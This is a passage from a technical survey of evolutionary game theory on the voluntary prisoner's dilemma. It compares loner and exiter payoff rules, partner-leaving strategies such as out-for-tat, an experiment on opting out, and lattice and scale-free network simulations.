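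Once cooperators have taken over, neither defectors nor exiters have any practical chance of replacing them. A population of 100 with rare mutations therefore cooperates almost all the time in the long run, even when exiters earn σ every round. In the one-shot game with the same selection strength, it spent 99.7% of its time at all-exit. Repetition accounts for this reversal, but cooperators can take a long time to take over. If half of all mutants at all-exit are cooperators, one takes over after about 5,000 mutations on average. If players compare totals for the whole match instead of payoffs per round, selection is five times as strong, and each cooperator's chance of taking over from all-exit falls to about one in 100 billion.

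*Iterated prisoner's dilemma in an asocial world dominated by loners* (Castro and Toro, 2008) examines the route through loners in groups. Its cooperators stop cooperating after the first round if their group contains a defector. The paper finds that they can invade a world of loners, even in sizeable groups, if mutation produces cooperators and defectors equally often. The model for pairs helps explain this condition. Equal numbers of new cooperators and defectors give f = 50%, well above the tipping point of 12.5% in the five-round example. The same newcomers would fail among exiters, because they would be too small a share of the whole population.

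Stable cooperation also depends on cooperators continuing to retaliate. In a population without defectors, unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as tit-for-tat players, so selection doesn't stop them from becoming common. A defector earns b from them in every round, not just the first. With b = 1.5 and q = 0.2, defectors can invade once fewer than (b − 1)/[b(1 − q)], or about 42%, of cooperators play tit-for-tat. Similarly, when Khodarinova and Webb add unconditional cooperators to their loner model, a population of conditional cooperators is no longer asymptotically stable. In their example with a 90% chance of another round, however, every path that starts with all strategies present still ends in some mix of conditional and unconditional cooperators.

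Opting out can contribute more to cooperation if players use it in response to earlier play. In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022) apply the loner rule and let players refuse any round and rejoin later. In their simulations of three-player groups, cooperation became almost universal under conditions where neither compulsory repeated games nor one-shot optional games produced much of it.

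## Repeated games in which players can leave partway

In Shen and colleagues' model, exiters decide before the first round whether to play, so they desert cooperators and defectors alike. A player who can leave partway has already seen what her partner does, and she will usually leave a defector. Any harm to the deserted partner then falls mainly on defectors, so a payoff rule that works against cooperation in the one-shot game can support it when players can leave partway.

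Geritz (2016), in *Quitting strategies*, points out that the effect of quitting depends on what follows, which may be a new partner, a different game or nothing. The same is true for the partner who stays behind. Most models use one of these designs:

| Design | The deserted partner's future | Like a loner's refusal if | Like an exiter's refusal if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit out one round | The match goes on | Both earn σ in that round | The partner earns nothing in that round |
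| End the match for good | No more rounds together | Both collect a fallback for the remaining rounds | Only the leaver collects one |
| Look for a new partner | The partner can also find someone new | Both wait on the same terms | The partner waits longer, or earns less while waiting |

### Sitting out a round with the same partner

Suppose a cooperator answers a defection by refusing the next round and then cooperates again. Her partner gains b − 1 by defecting. In the next round, if there is one, he earns τ instead of the 1 he would have earned from mutual cooperation. With q = 0.2 there is an 80% chance of another round, so his expected loss is 0.56 with loner payoffs and 0.80 with exiter payoffs. Either loss deters him at b = 1.5, where defecting gains him 0.5. At b = 1.7 defecting gains him 0.7, so only the exiter payoffs deter him.

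She could also refuse every remaining round. Against a constant defector in a five-round match, she then earns 0 once and σ four times, or 1.2 in total, whereas tit-for-tat earns 0. The defector collects 1.5 in the first round and τ in the other four. Full cooperation is therefore stable if matches last longer on average than

(b − τ)/(1 − τ)

rounds. This is 1.5 rounds with exiter payoffs, the same as for tit-for-tat, and about 1.7 with loner payoffs. Refusing is a slightly milder punishment than defecting when the defector keeps his fallback.

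The larger difference appears when almost everyone defects. Two defectors earn nothing from each other, so a cooperator who refuses to play after the first round can invade because she earns 1.2, or 0.7 if she loses 0.5 to the first defection. With that loss, tit-for-tat would end with −0.5 and would need a minimum share of cooperators to spread. This is why the tipping point can disappear in Khodarinova and Webb's loner model. In their example with ten-round matches, a conditional cooperator who meets a defector earns nothing in the first round and 2.5 in each of the other nine, for a total of 22.5, while two defectors earn 10 each.

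In the simulations by Chen, Zhou and Wang, players can refuse to play in any round by choosing the loner move. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* also includes this move, but there a refusal ends the pairing, and both players look for new partners.

### Ending the match for good

In *Modeling alliance activity* (2006), two allied firms play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and either can end the alliance for a fixed payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If this payoff recurs every round, ending the alliance gives the same payoffs as refusing to play in each remaining round, so the stability condition above also applies here.

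*Using an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Exit Option to Study Alliance Behavior* recommends that a firm whose partner has just defected give the partner a second chance, then decide whether to leave based on the value of the next best option. The recommendation is based on a tournament and a simulation.

For example, with the usual payoffs, suppose an average of five rounds remain and a partner who cooperates in the next round will keep cooperating. Leaving now earns the fallback of 0.3 per round, or 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 in total. Cooperating once more earns 5 if the partner reforms. If the partner doesn't, it earns 0 in that round and then 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 from the fallback. A second chance is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the partner reforms is above 8%. If the fallback were 0.8 per round, that probability would have to be above 44%.

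### Leaving for someone new

A player using "out-for-tat" cooperates until her partner defects, then leaves to find a new partner. Unlike a tit-for-tat player, she never defects. Some papers call the strategy "opt-for-tat" or "quit-for-tat" instead.

Vanberg and Congleton (1992), in *Rationality, Morality, and Exit*, used a simulated tournament to argue that morality and self-interest can be compatible. They proposed judging a moral disposition by how well it does against other general dispositions in a game that players can leave. In the tournament, a "moral program" that never defected but left after a defection succeeded against a variety of rivals, including tit-for-tat. Without the exit option, a player facing a defector would have to either retaliate or put up with the defections. As in any tournament, the result depends on which programs take part.

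*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a guarantee for the same strategy that doesn't depend on the rest of the field, as long as some potential partners cooperate. Over a long game, opt-for-tat earns what full cooperation would have paid, minus a fixed amount for the search:

[(average wait + 1) × R − S] / (chance that a new partner cooperates)

If R = 1, S = 0, the wait is one round and half of potential partners are cooperators, the search lowers a player's payoff by 4. She can therefore expect at least 56 from a 60-round game, compared with 60 if she had met a cooperator at the start.

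Defectors can also benefit from being able to leave. In *QUIT-for-TAT and the Endogenous Structure of Cooperation in Voluntary Dilemmas*, Scholz and Ahn (2011) discuss "roving defectors", who exploit a new partner in the first round and leave before the partner can retaliate. If the other players are cooperators and a new partner is always available, a roving defector earns b = 1.5 in every round, while the cooperators earn 1.

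Schuessler (1989), in *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity*, had already tested cooperation under conditions that favour such defectors. His strategies have no memory, players have no reputations, and defectors can't be identified or traced. Cooperation could still emerge, and he concluded that it is much more robust than most earlier analyses had suggested. The EdK-Group (2000), in *Exit, Anonymity and the Chances of Egoistical Cooperation*, repeated the test with more strategies, some designed to reform defectors by staying with them and others to exploit how the search for partners unfolds. A high level of cooperation could still persist.

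Anonymous cooperation can survive because defectors are overrepresented among the people looking for partners. Two cooperators who meet stay together and stop looking, while defectors are soon looking again and so increasingly meet one another. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Leave and let leave*, compare this to Gresham's law, by which worn banknotes circulate while people keep the good ones.

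Scholz and Ahn's own answer relies instead on players remembering who defected on them. In their experiment, groups of 14 people played for 20 periods and could have several partners at once. A quit-for-tat player never again proposes a game to someone who has defected on her, so a roving defector has at most 13 people to exploit. Each partnership paid each player 75 for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual defection, and the cost of maintaining partnerships rose with their number. Two or more constant defectors playing one another could earn at most 60.4 per period after costs, less than a player gets from a single lasting cooperative partner. Scholz and Ahn report that high-scoring participants used strategies that resembled quit-for-tat.

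### Tit-for-tat and leaving compared

How well leaving works as a punishment depends on how long players wait for a new match and on what the deserted player earns while waiting. As an example, a population of cooperators contains a single defector, with b = 1.5, σ = 0.3 and q = 0.2 as before. A player without a partner waits w rounds, earning τ in each if their partner walked out and σ otherwise.

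Cooperators almost always meet each other. They earn 1 per round for five rounds on average, then wait w rounds at 0.3 each, so they average (5 + 0.3w)/(5 + w) per round. If the cooperators play tit-for-tat and nobody can leave, the defector earns 1.5 in each match and σ while waiting between matches. If the cooperators leave after his first defection, he averages (1.5 + τw)/(1 + w) per round. Bold entries show where the defector earns more than the cooperators.

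| Wait for a new match | Cooperators | Defector facing tit-for-tat | Defector whose partners leave, τ = σ | Defector whose partners leave, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.30 | **1.50** | **1.50** |
| 1 round | 0.88 | 0.30 | **0.90** | 0.75 |
| 2 rounds | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 5 rounds | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With no wait, a lone defector loses nothing when his partner leaves, because he immediately finds another cooperator. With a one-round wait, defectors can invade if they get the full fallback payoff while waiting, but not if they get less than about 0.27. With a two-round wait, they cannot invade under either payoff rule.

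A defector suffers the exiter penalty only if he fails to anticipate the cooperator's departure. If he anticipates it, he can leave at the same moment, in which case both have opted out and both earn the loner's payoff σ.

The tit-for-tat column applies only if the defector can't leave. If he can, he defects once and leaves, and his payoff is again the one in the loner column. Because he has deserted the cooperator, exiter payoffs harm her instead of him. The option to leave therefore removes most of tit-for-tat's power to punish, whether or not cooperators ever leave.

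*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a simpler version of this comparison, in which players earn nothing while they wait for a new partner. A player who defects and leaves earns T in total for that round and the wait, while one who keeps cooperating earns R in each of those rounds. Defecting therefore earns less if (wait + 1) × R exceeds T. The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, which would mean that instant rematching deters defectors best.

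A cooperator who meets a defector should stay and retaliate only if the payoff from mutual defection, P, is higher than the average payoff she could earn by leaving. Suppose half of the available partners cooperate and the defectors never leave. If there is no wait, a cooperator who leaves defectors averages 0.83 per round, and one who stays and retaliates averages 0.50. With a five-round wait, the averages are 0.50 and 0.40. Leaving is always better in these examples because P is zero.

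### Coexistence with defectors

When new partners are available at once, the lone defector in the table does well, but defectors can't take over if cooperative pairs last long enough. As defectors become more common, they meet each other more often and their payoff falls. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a donation game. Every player, including a defector, leaves a defecting partner after one round. Two cooperators stay together until chance separates them, with probability q per round. All single players then find new partners immediately.

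Let a be the cooperators' share among single players, and suppose cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3. A cooperator who meets another earns 2 per round for 1/q rounds, and one who meets a defector loses 1 and is single again. Dividing her expected total by the expected number of rounds gives

[2a/q − (1 − a)] / [a/q + (1 − a)]

A defector plays one round per match and averages 3a. With q = 1/6, the two payoffs are equal when a is 12% or 54%. Because cooperators spend much less time single than defectors do, they make up 18% and 82% of the whole population at these values. Cooperation dies out below 18%, and the mixture at 82% is stable. In that mixture, someone looking for a partner has only a 54% chance of finding a cooperator, even though 82% of people cooperate.

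The stable mixture exists if

q < [(benefit − cost)/(benefit + cost)]²

For a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the right side is 1/4, so cooperative pairs must last more than four rounds on average. *Defectors’ intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game* credits the same condition to Křivan and Cressman and applies it to a two-player public goods game. In that game, pairs must last more than 1/(r − 1)² rounds, which is also four when r = 1.5.

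Izquierdo and colleagues reach the same threshold with a different model. Each player survives a round with a fixed probability, and pairs separate when one partner dies. Their main example has T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which is the same donation game with 1 added to every payoff. Their formula gives a minimum survival probability of 0.866. At that minimum, both partners survive a round with probability 0.75, so a pair again has to last four rounds on average.

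A simulation of 400 players used eight strategies, covering every combination of cooperating or defecting, staying or leaving after cooperation, and staying or leaving after defection. Players with an expected life of under 8 rounds hardly cooperated. With an expected life above 30 rounds, the population settled into a largely cooperative state from every starting point tested. At 20 rounds, it could move between a state with almost no cooperation and one in which about 68% of pairs cooperated.

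In an extension, single players had only a 50% chance of finding a match in each period and earned 1 while they waited. Cooperation became possible at shorter lifetimes, and a larger share of those who played cooperated. Izquierdo and colleagues explain that defectors separate more often and so bear most of the loss from waiting. Everyone who waits earns the same, as under the loner rule. A lower payoff for deserted players would shift still more of that loss onto defectors.

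### The experiment on opting out

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 264 students at Beijing Normal University. In each round, two cooperators earned 4 points each and two defectors earned 2 each, while a defector who met a cooperator earned 5 and left the cooperator with 1. One group played a standard repeated game in which each pair had a 5/6 chance of continuing. A second group changed partners every round. The other three groups played the standard game, except that either player could also leave after any round. Players without a partner were then paired at random.

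| Condition | Cooperation over 60 rounds | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners can't leave | 72% | 64% | 80% |
| Partners can leave | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| New partner every round | 32% | 39% | 28% |

Students stayed with their partner 92% of the time after the partner cooperated and 53% of the time after the partner defected. Zhang and colleagues ran a statistical test on each student's choices and classified 85% of students as following out-for-tat, meaning that they left defectors significantly more often than cooperators. This is a loose version of the strategy, since many of these students stayed with defectors for a while and some retaliated by defecting.

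The steady level of cooperation fits the predicted coexistence, but 56% is well below the predicted 82%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to pairs that continued after a defection, which the model rules out. The option to leave also reduced cooperation compared with the standard repeated game, where students could use tit-for-tat effectively because a defector couldn't leave. However, each of the two comparison conditions had only one group, so some of the difference may reflect the particular people in it.

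### Starting with a defection

More elaborate strategies can invade the mixture of defectors and leaving cooperators. Izquierdo and colleagues describe one that defects in the first round, stays only if its partner also defected, and cooperates from then on. It can replace the defectors in the mixture because it does as well as they do against others and much better against copies of itself.

Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) studied such strategies in *Repeated games with partner choice*, which first appeared as a Tinbergen Institute discussion paper in 2024. If players can leave and find new partners immediately, no equilibrium has everyone cooperating from the first round, because a player who kept defecting and moving on to new partners would always do better. An opening round of mutual defection can solve this problem. Researchers call that round a trust-building phase, although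 the trust comes from the decision to stay afterwards.

In an example with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and an 80% chance that a pair survives each round, players who all cooperate from the start earn 2 per round, while a defector who moves from partner to partner earns 3. If everyone defects once before cooperating, they average 1.6, a fifth less than if they had cooperated from the start. A constant defector then earns nothing in the first round and 3 in the second, if the match lasts that long, before his partner leaves. He averages 1.33, which is less than the cooperators earn.

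Graser and colleagues then simulated evolution in a population of 100 players whose strategies could be almost arbitrarily complex. They represented each strategy as a small machine in which each state specifies whether to cooperate, defect or leave, and they let mutations change the machines. They varied the benefit-to-cost ratio from 1 to 6 and the chance that a pair survives each round from 1% to 95%, and ran every combination with and without the option to leave.

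Cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave at every combination, and 42% higher on average. Graser and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact number, because it would be larger if the benefit-to-cost ratios stopped at 5 and smaller if they went up to 7.

Part of the increase occurs because populations escape universal defection faster. Where everyone defects, a strategy that defects and then leaves earns the same as everyone else, so it can take over by chance. Once it has, a mutant that defects once, stays, and then cooperates with anyone who also stayed has an advantage. Two such mutants who meet form a lasting cooperative pair, while the other players keep changing partners and earning nothing. Graser and colleagues prove that this route to cooperation is possible however short matches are. The corresponding route without the option to leave requires a minimum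 chance of another round.

Cooperation can also last longer when players punish by leaving. In one population, players defect once, then cooperate, and leave if their partner defects later. In a second, they play the same way but punish a later defection by defecting for the rest of the match. With the numbers above, a lone constant defector who doesn't leave averages 1.33 in the first population and 0.48 in the second. But as defectors become more common, those whose partners have left them mostly meet each other, which makes the first population harder to invade if the benefit from cooperation is large enough and matches are long enough. When the two kinds of cooperator compete directly, those who leave do better unless defectors are so common that cooperation is already failing.

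These simulations and the Beijing experiment gave opposite results on whether the option to leave raises cooperation, but they measure different things. The simulated averages cover long histories in which cooperation repeatedly collapses and recovers, so faster recovery raises them. The students played for only about 40 minutes and cooperated 64% of the time from the start in the standard game, so there was no collapse to recover from. The simulations also exclude errors, waiting and any information about a new partner's past.

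### What a player can enforce when the other may quit

In some repeated games, one player can impose a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other does. Tit-for-tat, for example, makes their average payoffs almost equal in a very long match. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player who defects while tit-for-tat cooperates takes a 5-point lead. He can't exploit it again until he has cooperated while it defects, which cancels the lead. But if he can quit, he can defect in the first round and leave with 5 points to his partner's 0.

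Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, proves that this problem is general. Suppose player X wants to enforce a linear relation between her total payoff, Y's total payoff and the expected number of rounds, against every strategy of Y that gives the match a finite expected length. She succeeds only if the relation balances on average in every round that could occur, whichever move Y makes. If some round didn't balance, the sum would depend on whether Y quit just before or just after it, so the relation couldn't hold in both cases. X can no longer let a later round correct an earlier one, because Y decides whether the later round takes place.

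In the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, balancing every round forces X to cooperate with the same probability p throughout, regardless of what Y has done. The only relations she can enforce are

(1 + p) × X's total + (4 − p) × Y's total = 5(1 + 3p − p²) × expected number of rounds

For p = 0.5, this becomes 1.5 × X's total + 3.5 × Y's total = 11.25 × the number of rounds. If Y cooperates, X averages 4 per round and Y averages 1.5, which gives 6 + 5.25 = 11.25. If Y defects, X averages 0.5 and Y averages 3, which gives 0.75 + 10.5 = 11.25. The weighted sum of the totals is therefore 11.25 if Y quits after one round and 45 if he quits after four. The factor 1 + 3p − p² is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so the equation always includes the number of rounds, and X can't enforce a relation between total payoffs alone.

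This last conclusion depends on what the players earn after the match. Kangas sets that payoff to zero, below the 1 from mutual defection, and notes that other final payoffs would change the equations. In a voluntary prisoner's dilemma, the opt-out payoff lies between P and R. Suppose both players fall back on 2 per round, as loners would, and we count only what each gains or loses relative to 2 while the match lasts. The right side becomes 5(3p − p² − 1) times the expected number of rounds, which is zero at p ≈ 0.38. The number of rounds then drops out, and the relation that remains is

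1.38 × X's gain + 3.62 × Y's gain = 0

The same calculation gives one such p for any fallback between P and R. Both weights are always positive, so whenever X enforces this relation, one player can do better than the fallback only if the other does worse.

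## Players who meet only their neighbours

In a large well-mixed population that plays once, everyone ends up opting out under either rule. But most people deal with the same few neighbours, colleagues or suppliers, which lets cooperators who are next to one another do well even when cooperators are rare overall. In simulations of such populations, cooperation can last with either loners or exiters, even though the players have no memory and never retaliate.

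### How the simulations work

Szabó and Hauert simulated loners and Shen and colleagues simulated exiters, using almost the same procedure. Their basic population is a square lattice, a grid on which each player has four neighbours, one above, one below, and one on each side. The grid wraps around at the edges, so nobody has fewer than four. Each player makes the same move against all four neighbours and adds up the four payoffs. A player who opts out therefore always earns 4σ.

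The program then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a player at random, and pick one of her neighbours at random.
2. Add up what each of them earns from their own four neighbours.
3. Let the player copy the neighbour's move with the probability given by the formula for small populations, applied to these two totals.

That formula is called the Fermi rule. Both studies use 1/K for the selection strength s, so a larger K means more noise. They set K = 0.1, which gives a player a 95% chance of copying a neighbour who earns 0.3 more, a 50% chance of copying one who earns the same, and a 5% chance of copying one who earns 0.3 less. Because the rule compares total payoffs from four games, K = 0.1 corresponds to s = 40 in average payoffs, which is strong selection.

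Neither program includes mutation, so a move that dies out can't return, which makes population size important. Szabó and Hauert used lattices of 160,000 players, or up to 640,000 near the thresholds, and random networks of up to a million. Shen and colleagues typically used 5,000 players, ran the program for 50,000 steps and averaged the last 5,000. *Cooperation for volunteering and partially random partnerships* (Szabó and Vukov, 2004) used more than a million players because smaller populations soon lost all but one move by chance.

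### Loners on lattices and random networks

Szabó and Hauert studied only σ = 0.3. On the lattice, if b is below about 1.026, loners die out and cooperators and defectors coexist. Above that value, all three types coexist up to b = 2. Without an option to refuse, cooperators on a lattice disappear when b is only about 1.034, according to Tan, Lu and colleagues (*Prediction of social dilemmas in networked populations via graph neural networks*, 2024). Loners therefore let cooperators survive at almost any value of b that the weak game allows.

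The three types survive by replacing one another in turn across the lattice. Defectors spread into a patch of cooperators until most of their neighbours are defectors too. Loners then replace the defectors, and nearby cooperators replace the loners. Every site goes through this cycle, but different parts of the lattice are at different stages, so the shares in the whole population hardly change. In a well-mixed population, the same cycle ends with only loners because cooperators become too rare everywhere at once. On the lattice, some cooperators are usually close enough to the loners to restart the cycle.

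As the temptation b increases, defectors become rarer and loners more common. Szabó and Vukov explain that defectors who spread faster give loners more territory to take over and leave fewer cooperators, the only type that displaces loners. When they set S to −0.1 instead of 0 in their simulations, they still found coexistence on the lattice at b = 1.5, so coexistence does not depend on the weak game's tie between P and S.

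Szabó and Hauert then moved the players to a random regular graph, in which everyone still has four neighbours but the links run between random members of the population. The outcome now depends much more on b:

| Temptation b | Outcome with loners, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.039 | Loners die out |
| 1.039 to 1.485 | All three coexist at steady shares |
| 1.485 to about 1.82 | All three coexist, but their shares rise and fall across the whole population |
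| Above about 1.82 | The swings grow until one type dies out |

The type that dies out first determines the ending. If cooperators go first, loners displace the defectors. If loners go first, defectors displace the cooperators. In runs with a million players at b = 1.8, about 87% ended with only loners and 13% with only defectors. (This example lies slightly below the threshold of 1.82, which is approximate.)

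A few random links are enough to cause these population-wide swings. When Szabó and Vukov rewired 3% of the lattice's links, the swings began at about b = 1.38. When players kept their usual neighbours but each neighbour had a 3% chance of being replaced by a stranger for one step, the swings began at about b = 1.20. Long-distance links spread a local surge of defectors or loners to other parts of the population, which then go through the cycle at the same time.

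Pair approximation, a set of equations that tracks how often each type has each other type as a neighbour, predicts much of this without a simulation. For the random graph, it gives the three thresholds as 1.049, 1.467 and about 1.85, close to the simulated values. The equations are the same for the lattice, because both networks have four neighbours per player, so they wrongly predict population-wide swings on the lattice too. The method works better on the random graph because it ignores short loops of links, which are rare there and common on a lattice.

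Szabó and Hauert also found that cooperation raised average earnings above a loner's income on both networks, though earnings stayed far below those under full cooperation and were lower on the random graph than on the other network. But in the spatial game of Hauert and Szabó, where a loner's income was close to the payoff from mutual cooperation, the average player earned less than a loner while all three types coexisted.

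The results also depend on how players update. In *Risk and interaction aversion*, Canova and Arenzon (2017) repeated the lattice simulations with everyone updating at the same time instead of one by one. They again found coexistence up to b = 2, but loners died out only when b was below about 1.013. In *Spatial prisoner's dilemma game with volunteering in Newman-Watts small-world networks*, Wu, Xu and colleagues had players compare average payoffs, favour richer neighbours when choosing whom to copy, and sometimes switch at random when all their neighbours made the same move and earned the same. Strong swings then appeared at low temptation and only weak ones at high temptation, the reverse of what Szabó and Hauert found. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the random switching, which breaks up large clusters of defectors before they can cause a swing.

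### Exiters on the same networks

Shen and colleagues varied the exit payoff as well as the temptation. These are their results on the lattice for two values of b, with σ between −0.1 and 1:

| Who survives | b = 1.02 | b = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only defectors | Never | σ of 0 or less |
| Cooperators and defectors | σ up to about 0.45 | Never |
| All three types | About 0.45 to 0.50 | 0 to about 0.49 |
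| Only cooperators | About 0.50 to 0.52 | About 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Only exiters | Above about 0.52 | Above about 0.52 |

The boundary between the two patterns is at b ≈ 1.04, close to the point where cooperators fail on a lattice without an exit option. Below it, cooperators can survive against defectors by forming clusters, but above it they depend on exiters to limit the spread of defectors. At b = 1.4, all three types survive with any positive exit payoff up to about 0.49.

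The strategies' shares don't change smoothly with the exit payoff, σ. At b = 1.4, exiters gain on defectors as σ rises above about 0.21, lose ground to cooperators from about 0.30, and gain on defectors again from about 0.44. When exiters displace defectors, they remove the main threat to cooperators, who then spread at the exiters' expense.

The narrow strip of full cooperation is an extreme case of this. At these exit payoffs, exiters spread so strongly that they eliminate all defectors. A tiny fraction of cooperators survives and, with no defectors left, takes over the lattice. If σ is slightly higher, exiters eliminate the cooperators first and the defectors soon afterwards. The strip is wider when temptation is very high. For b above about 1.90, only cooperators remain at exit payoffs from about 0.30 to 0.52. Strong temptation helps cooperators here because it ultimately helps exiters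 spread and eliminate the defectors.

Both edges of the strip depend on whether the last few players survive. A larger lattice gives both defectors and cooperators more places to survive, which would make full cooperation less common near the lower edge and more common near the upper edge. Shen and colleagues report that they eliminated the effects of population size, but they used 5,000 players, so these runs would be worth repeating on a lattice as large as Szabó and Hauert's.

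Rewiring 3% of the links changed little, apart from somewhat larger swings and easier coexistence at b = 1.02. Rewiring 99%, which makes the network nearly random, let defectors take over at b = 1.4 when the exit payoff σ was between about 0.30 and 0.35, although exiters do well on either side of this range. As σ increased from 0.25 to 0.30, the number of exiters swung more widely, until none were left at the low point of a swing. Defectors then displaced the cooperators.

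Shen and colleagues relate the size of the swings to the number of squares (closed loops of four links) in the network. The swings grew as they rewired more links, which took the network from a lattice with many squares towards a random graph with almost none.

### Counting a cooperator's neighbours

In a well-mixed population, cooperators can displace exiters only if they make up more than a share σ of the population. On a lattice, they need that share only among their own neighbours. We can see this by counting neighbours around a small group of cooperators with no defectors nearby. We calculated the count below from the two payoff matrices, and it does not appear in either study.

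When two neighbouring cooperators are surrounded by players who opt out, each cooperator earns 1 from the other and τ from each of her three remaining neighbours. The surrounding players each earn 4σ.

- With loners, each cooperator earns 1 + 3σ. This is more than 4σ whenever σ is below 1.
- With exiters, each cooperator earns 1. This is more than 4σ only if σ is below 1/4.

In a two-by-two block, each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours. She earns 2 + 2σ among loners, which again exceeds 4σ for any σ below 1. Among exiters she earns 2, which exceeds 4σ only if σ is below 1/2. A cooperator on the straight edge of a large patch has three cooperating neighbours, so she earns 3 among exiters, which exceeds 4σ only if σ is below 3/4.

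| Cooperating neighbours | Example | She outearns loners if | She outearns exiters if | Her total at σ = 0.3, loners | Her total at σ = 0.3, exiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alone | Never, they tie | Never | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | Pair | σ < 1 | σ < 1/4 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 2 | Block of four | σ < 1 | σ < 1/2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 3 | Straight edge | σ < 1 | σ < 3/4 | 3.3 | 3 |

At σ = 0.3, a player who opts out earns 1.2. A pair of cooperators can therefore expand among loners but usually not among exiters, while a block of four can expand among both. A pair outearns players who opt out only if an abandoned partner receives more than about 0.07, or 22% of the fallback payoff.

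The Fermi rule turns these comparisons into probabilities. Before we take payoffs into account, a cooperator and a neighbour who opts out are equally likely to be picked to consider copying the other. The probability that a group's next change is growth therefore equals the probability that an outside neighbour copies a member of the group after picking her. At σ = 0.3, this probability is 99.9% for a pair of cooperators among loners and 12% for a pair among exiters. A lone cooperator among loners has an even chance of gaining a companion before she disappears, while among exiters her chance is about 6 in a million.

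For a block of four among exiters, the probability falls quickly around σ = 1/2:

| Exit payoff σ | Block's total | Exiter's total | Next change is growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.52 | 2 | 2.08 | 31% |
| 0.60 | 2 | 2.40 | 2% |

This is close to the 0.52 at which exiters took over in the simulations. The agreement makes sense if the cooperators who survive the exiters' spread are in small groups, which fits Shen and colleagues' remark that only a tiny fraction of cooperators are left. But the count omits defectors and doesn't determine how many groups will survive, so part of the agreement may be luck.

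The starting arrangement should also matter. Between σ = 1/2 and 3/4, a large solid patch of cooperators should lose players at its corners and gain them along its sides, at least at first. At σ = 0.6, cooperators die out from a random start, but they might spread if the simulation began with such a patch surrounded by exiters. So 0.52 may not be the highest exit payoff at which cooperation can survive on a lattice.

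### Networks with hubs

Some real networks contain hubs, people with far more connections than most. Shen and colleagues modelled such networks as scale-free networks built by the Barabási-Albert method, in which each new player tends to link to players who already have many links. Cooperators remained common even at b = 2, as long as the exit payoff was below about 0.48. Above that, exiters became steadily more common, but they took over only at about 0.91. At b = 4, twice the weak game's usual limit, some cooperation survived but defectors were more common.

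The three types coexist here without replacing one another in a cycle. Hubs mostly cooperate, and players with few links switch between defecting and exiting.

*Evolutionary games on graphs* explains why hubs favour cooperation in the game without an exit option. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are linked to each other, and each has 49 other neighbours, half of whom cooperate. The defector earns more at first, but both hubs earn more than most of their neighbours, so the neighbours copy them. The defector's income collapses as his neighbours become defectors, while the cooperator's income rises as hers become cooperators. Eventually the defector copies her.

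An exiting hub is harder to beat, because its payoff doesn't fall when others copy it. With 50 neighbours and σ = 0.3, it always earns 15. A cooperating hub with 50 neighbours earns more than that when over 30% of them cooperate, so the threshold is again σ, applied here to the hub's own neighbours.

These figures assume that an exiter earns σ from every link. That is reasonable for a wholesaler who has a separate fallback for each of 50 customers, but a farmer who leaves a collective has only one plot of his own, however many neighbours he used to work with. If exiters earned 0.3 in total, a hub with 50 links would earn 0.3 by exiting instead of 15. We could correct for this on a lattice by rescaling σ, since everyone has four neighbours, but on a scale-free network the correction depends on how many neighbours each player has.

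Other work on scale-free networks also suggests that the way payoffs are calculated affects cooperation. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, gradually moved from total payoffs to payoffs divided by the number of neighbours. As they did so, hubs helped cooperation less, and with full division the results matched those on regular networks. Miȩkisz and Mohamadichamgavi (2025), in *Phase transitions in the Prisoner’s Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph*, subtracted a fixed amount from players' payoffs for each link. As that amount rose, cooperation dropped abruptly from almost complete to a much lower level.

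A cost per link would have no effect on a lattice, because it would lower every player's total payoff by the same amount. We can therefore subtract σ from every entry of the payoff matrix on a lattice without changing the outcome. This doesn't work on a scale-free network, where the subtraction takes 15 from a player with 50 links but only 1.2 from a player with four.

### Whether the partner's payoff matters on a network

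Exiters produce cyclic dominance on networks, as loners do. Shen and colleagues conclude from this that what loners' partners receive is "practically irrelevant for the observed dynamic phenomena". They did not run their own simulations of loners, so the conclusion relies on a comparison with earlier work.

The two studies do support part of it. On the lattice at σ = 0.3, all three types coexist over most of the range of b under both rules, and more players opt out as b rises. The payoffs help explain why. The partner's payoff has no effect when defectors invade cooperators and nobody nearby opts out, and it has little effect when someone who opts out meets a patch of defectors. She earns 1.2, and a defector next to her earns 0.3 with loners or 0 with exiters, so at K = 0.1 he is almost certain to copy her in either case. Only the last step of the cycle, in which cooperators displace those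 who opt out, depends strongly on τ. At σ = 0.3, a block of four cooperators can displace them under both rules.

This shows that the cycle can run without a payoff to the abandoned partner. It doesn't show that the payoff has no effect on where the cycle runs or how it ends, and the published results differ on both:

| Setting | Loners, σ = 0.3 (Szabó and Hauert) | Exiters (Shen and colleagues) |
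|---|---|---|
| Lattice, lowest b at which those who opt out survive | 1.026 | About 1.04 over most of the range of σ |
| Lattice, b above 1.90 | All three coexist | Only cooperators, for σ from about 0.30 to 0.52 |
| Random graph, b = 1.4 | Steady coexistence | Wide swings at σ = 0.30; exiters die out from about 0.30 to 0.35 |
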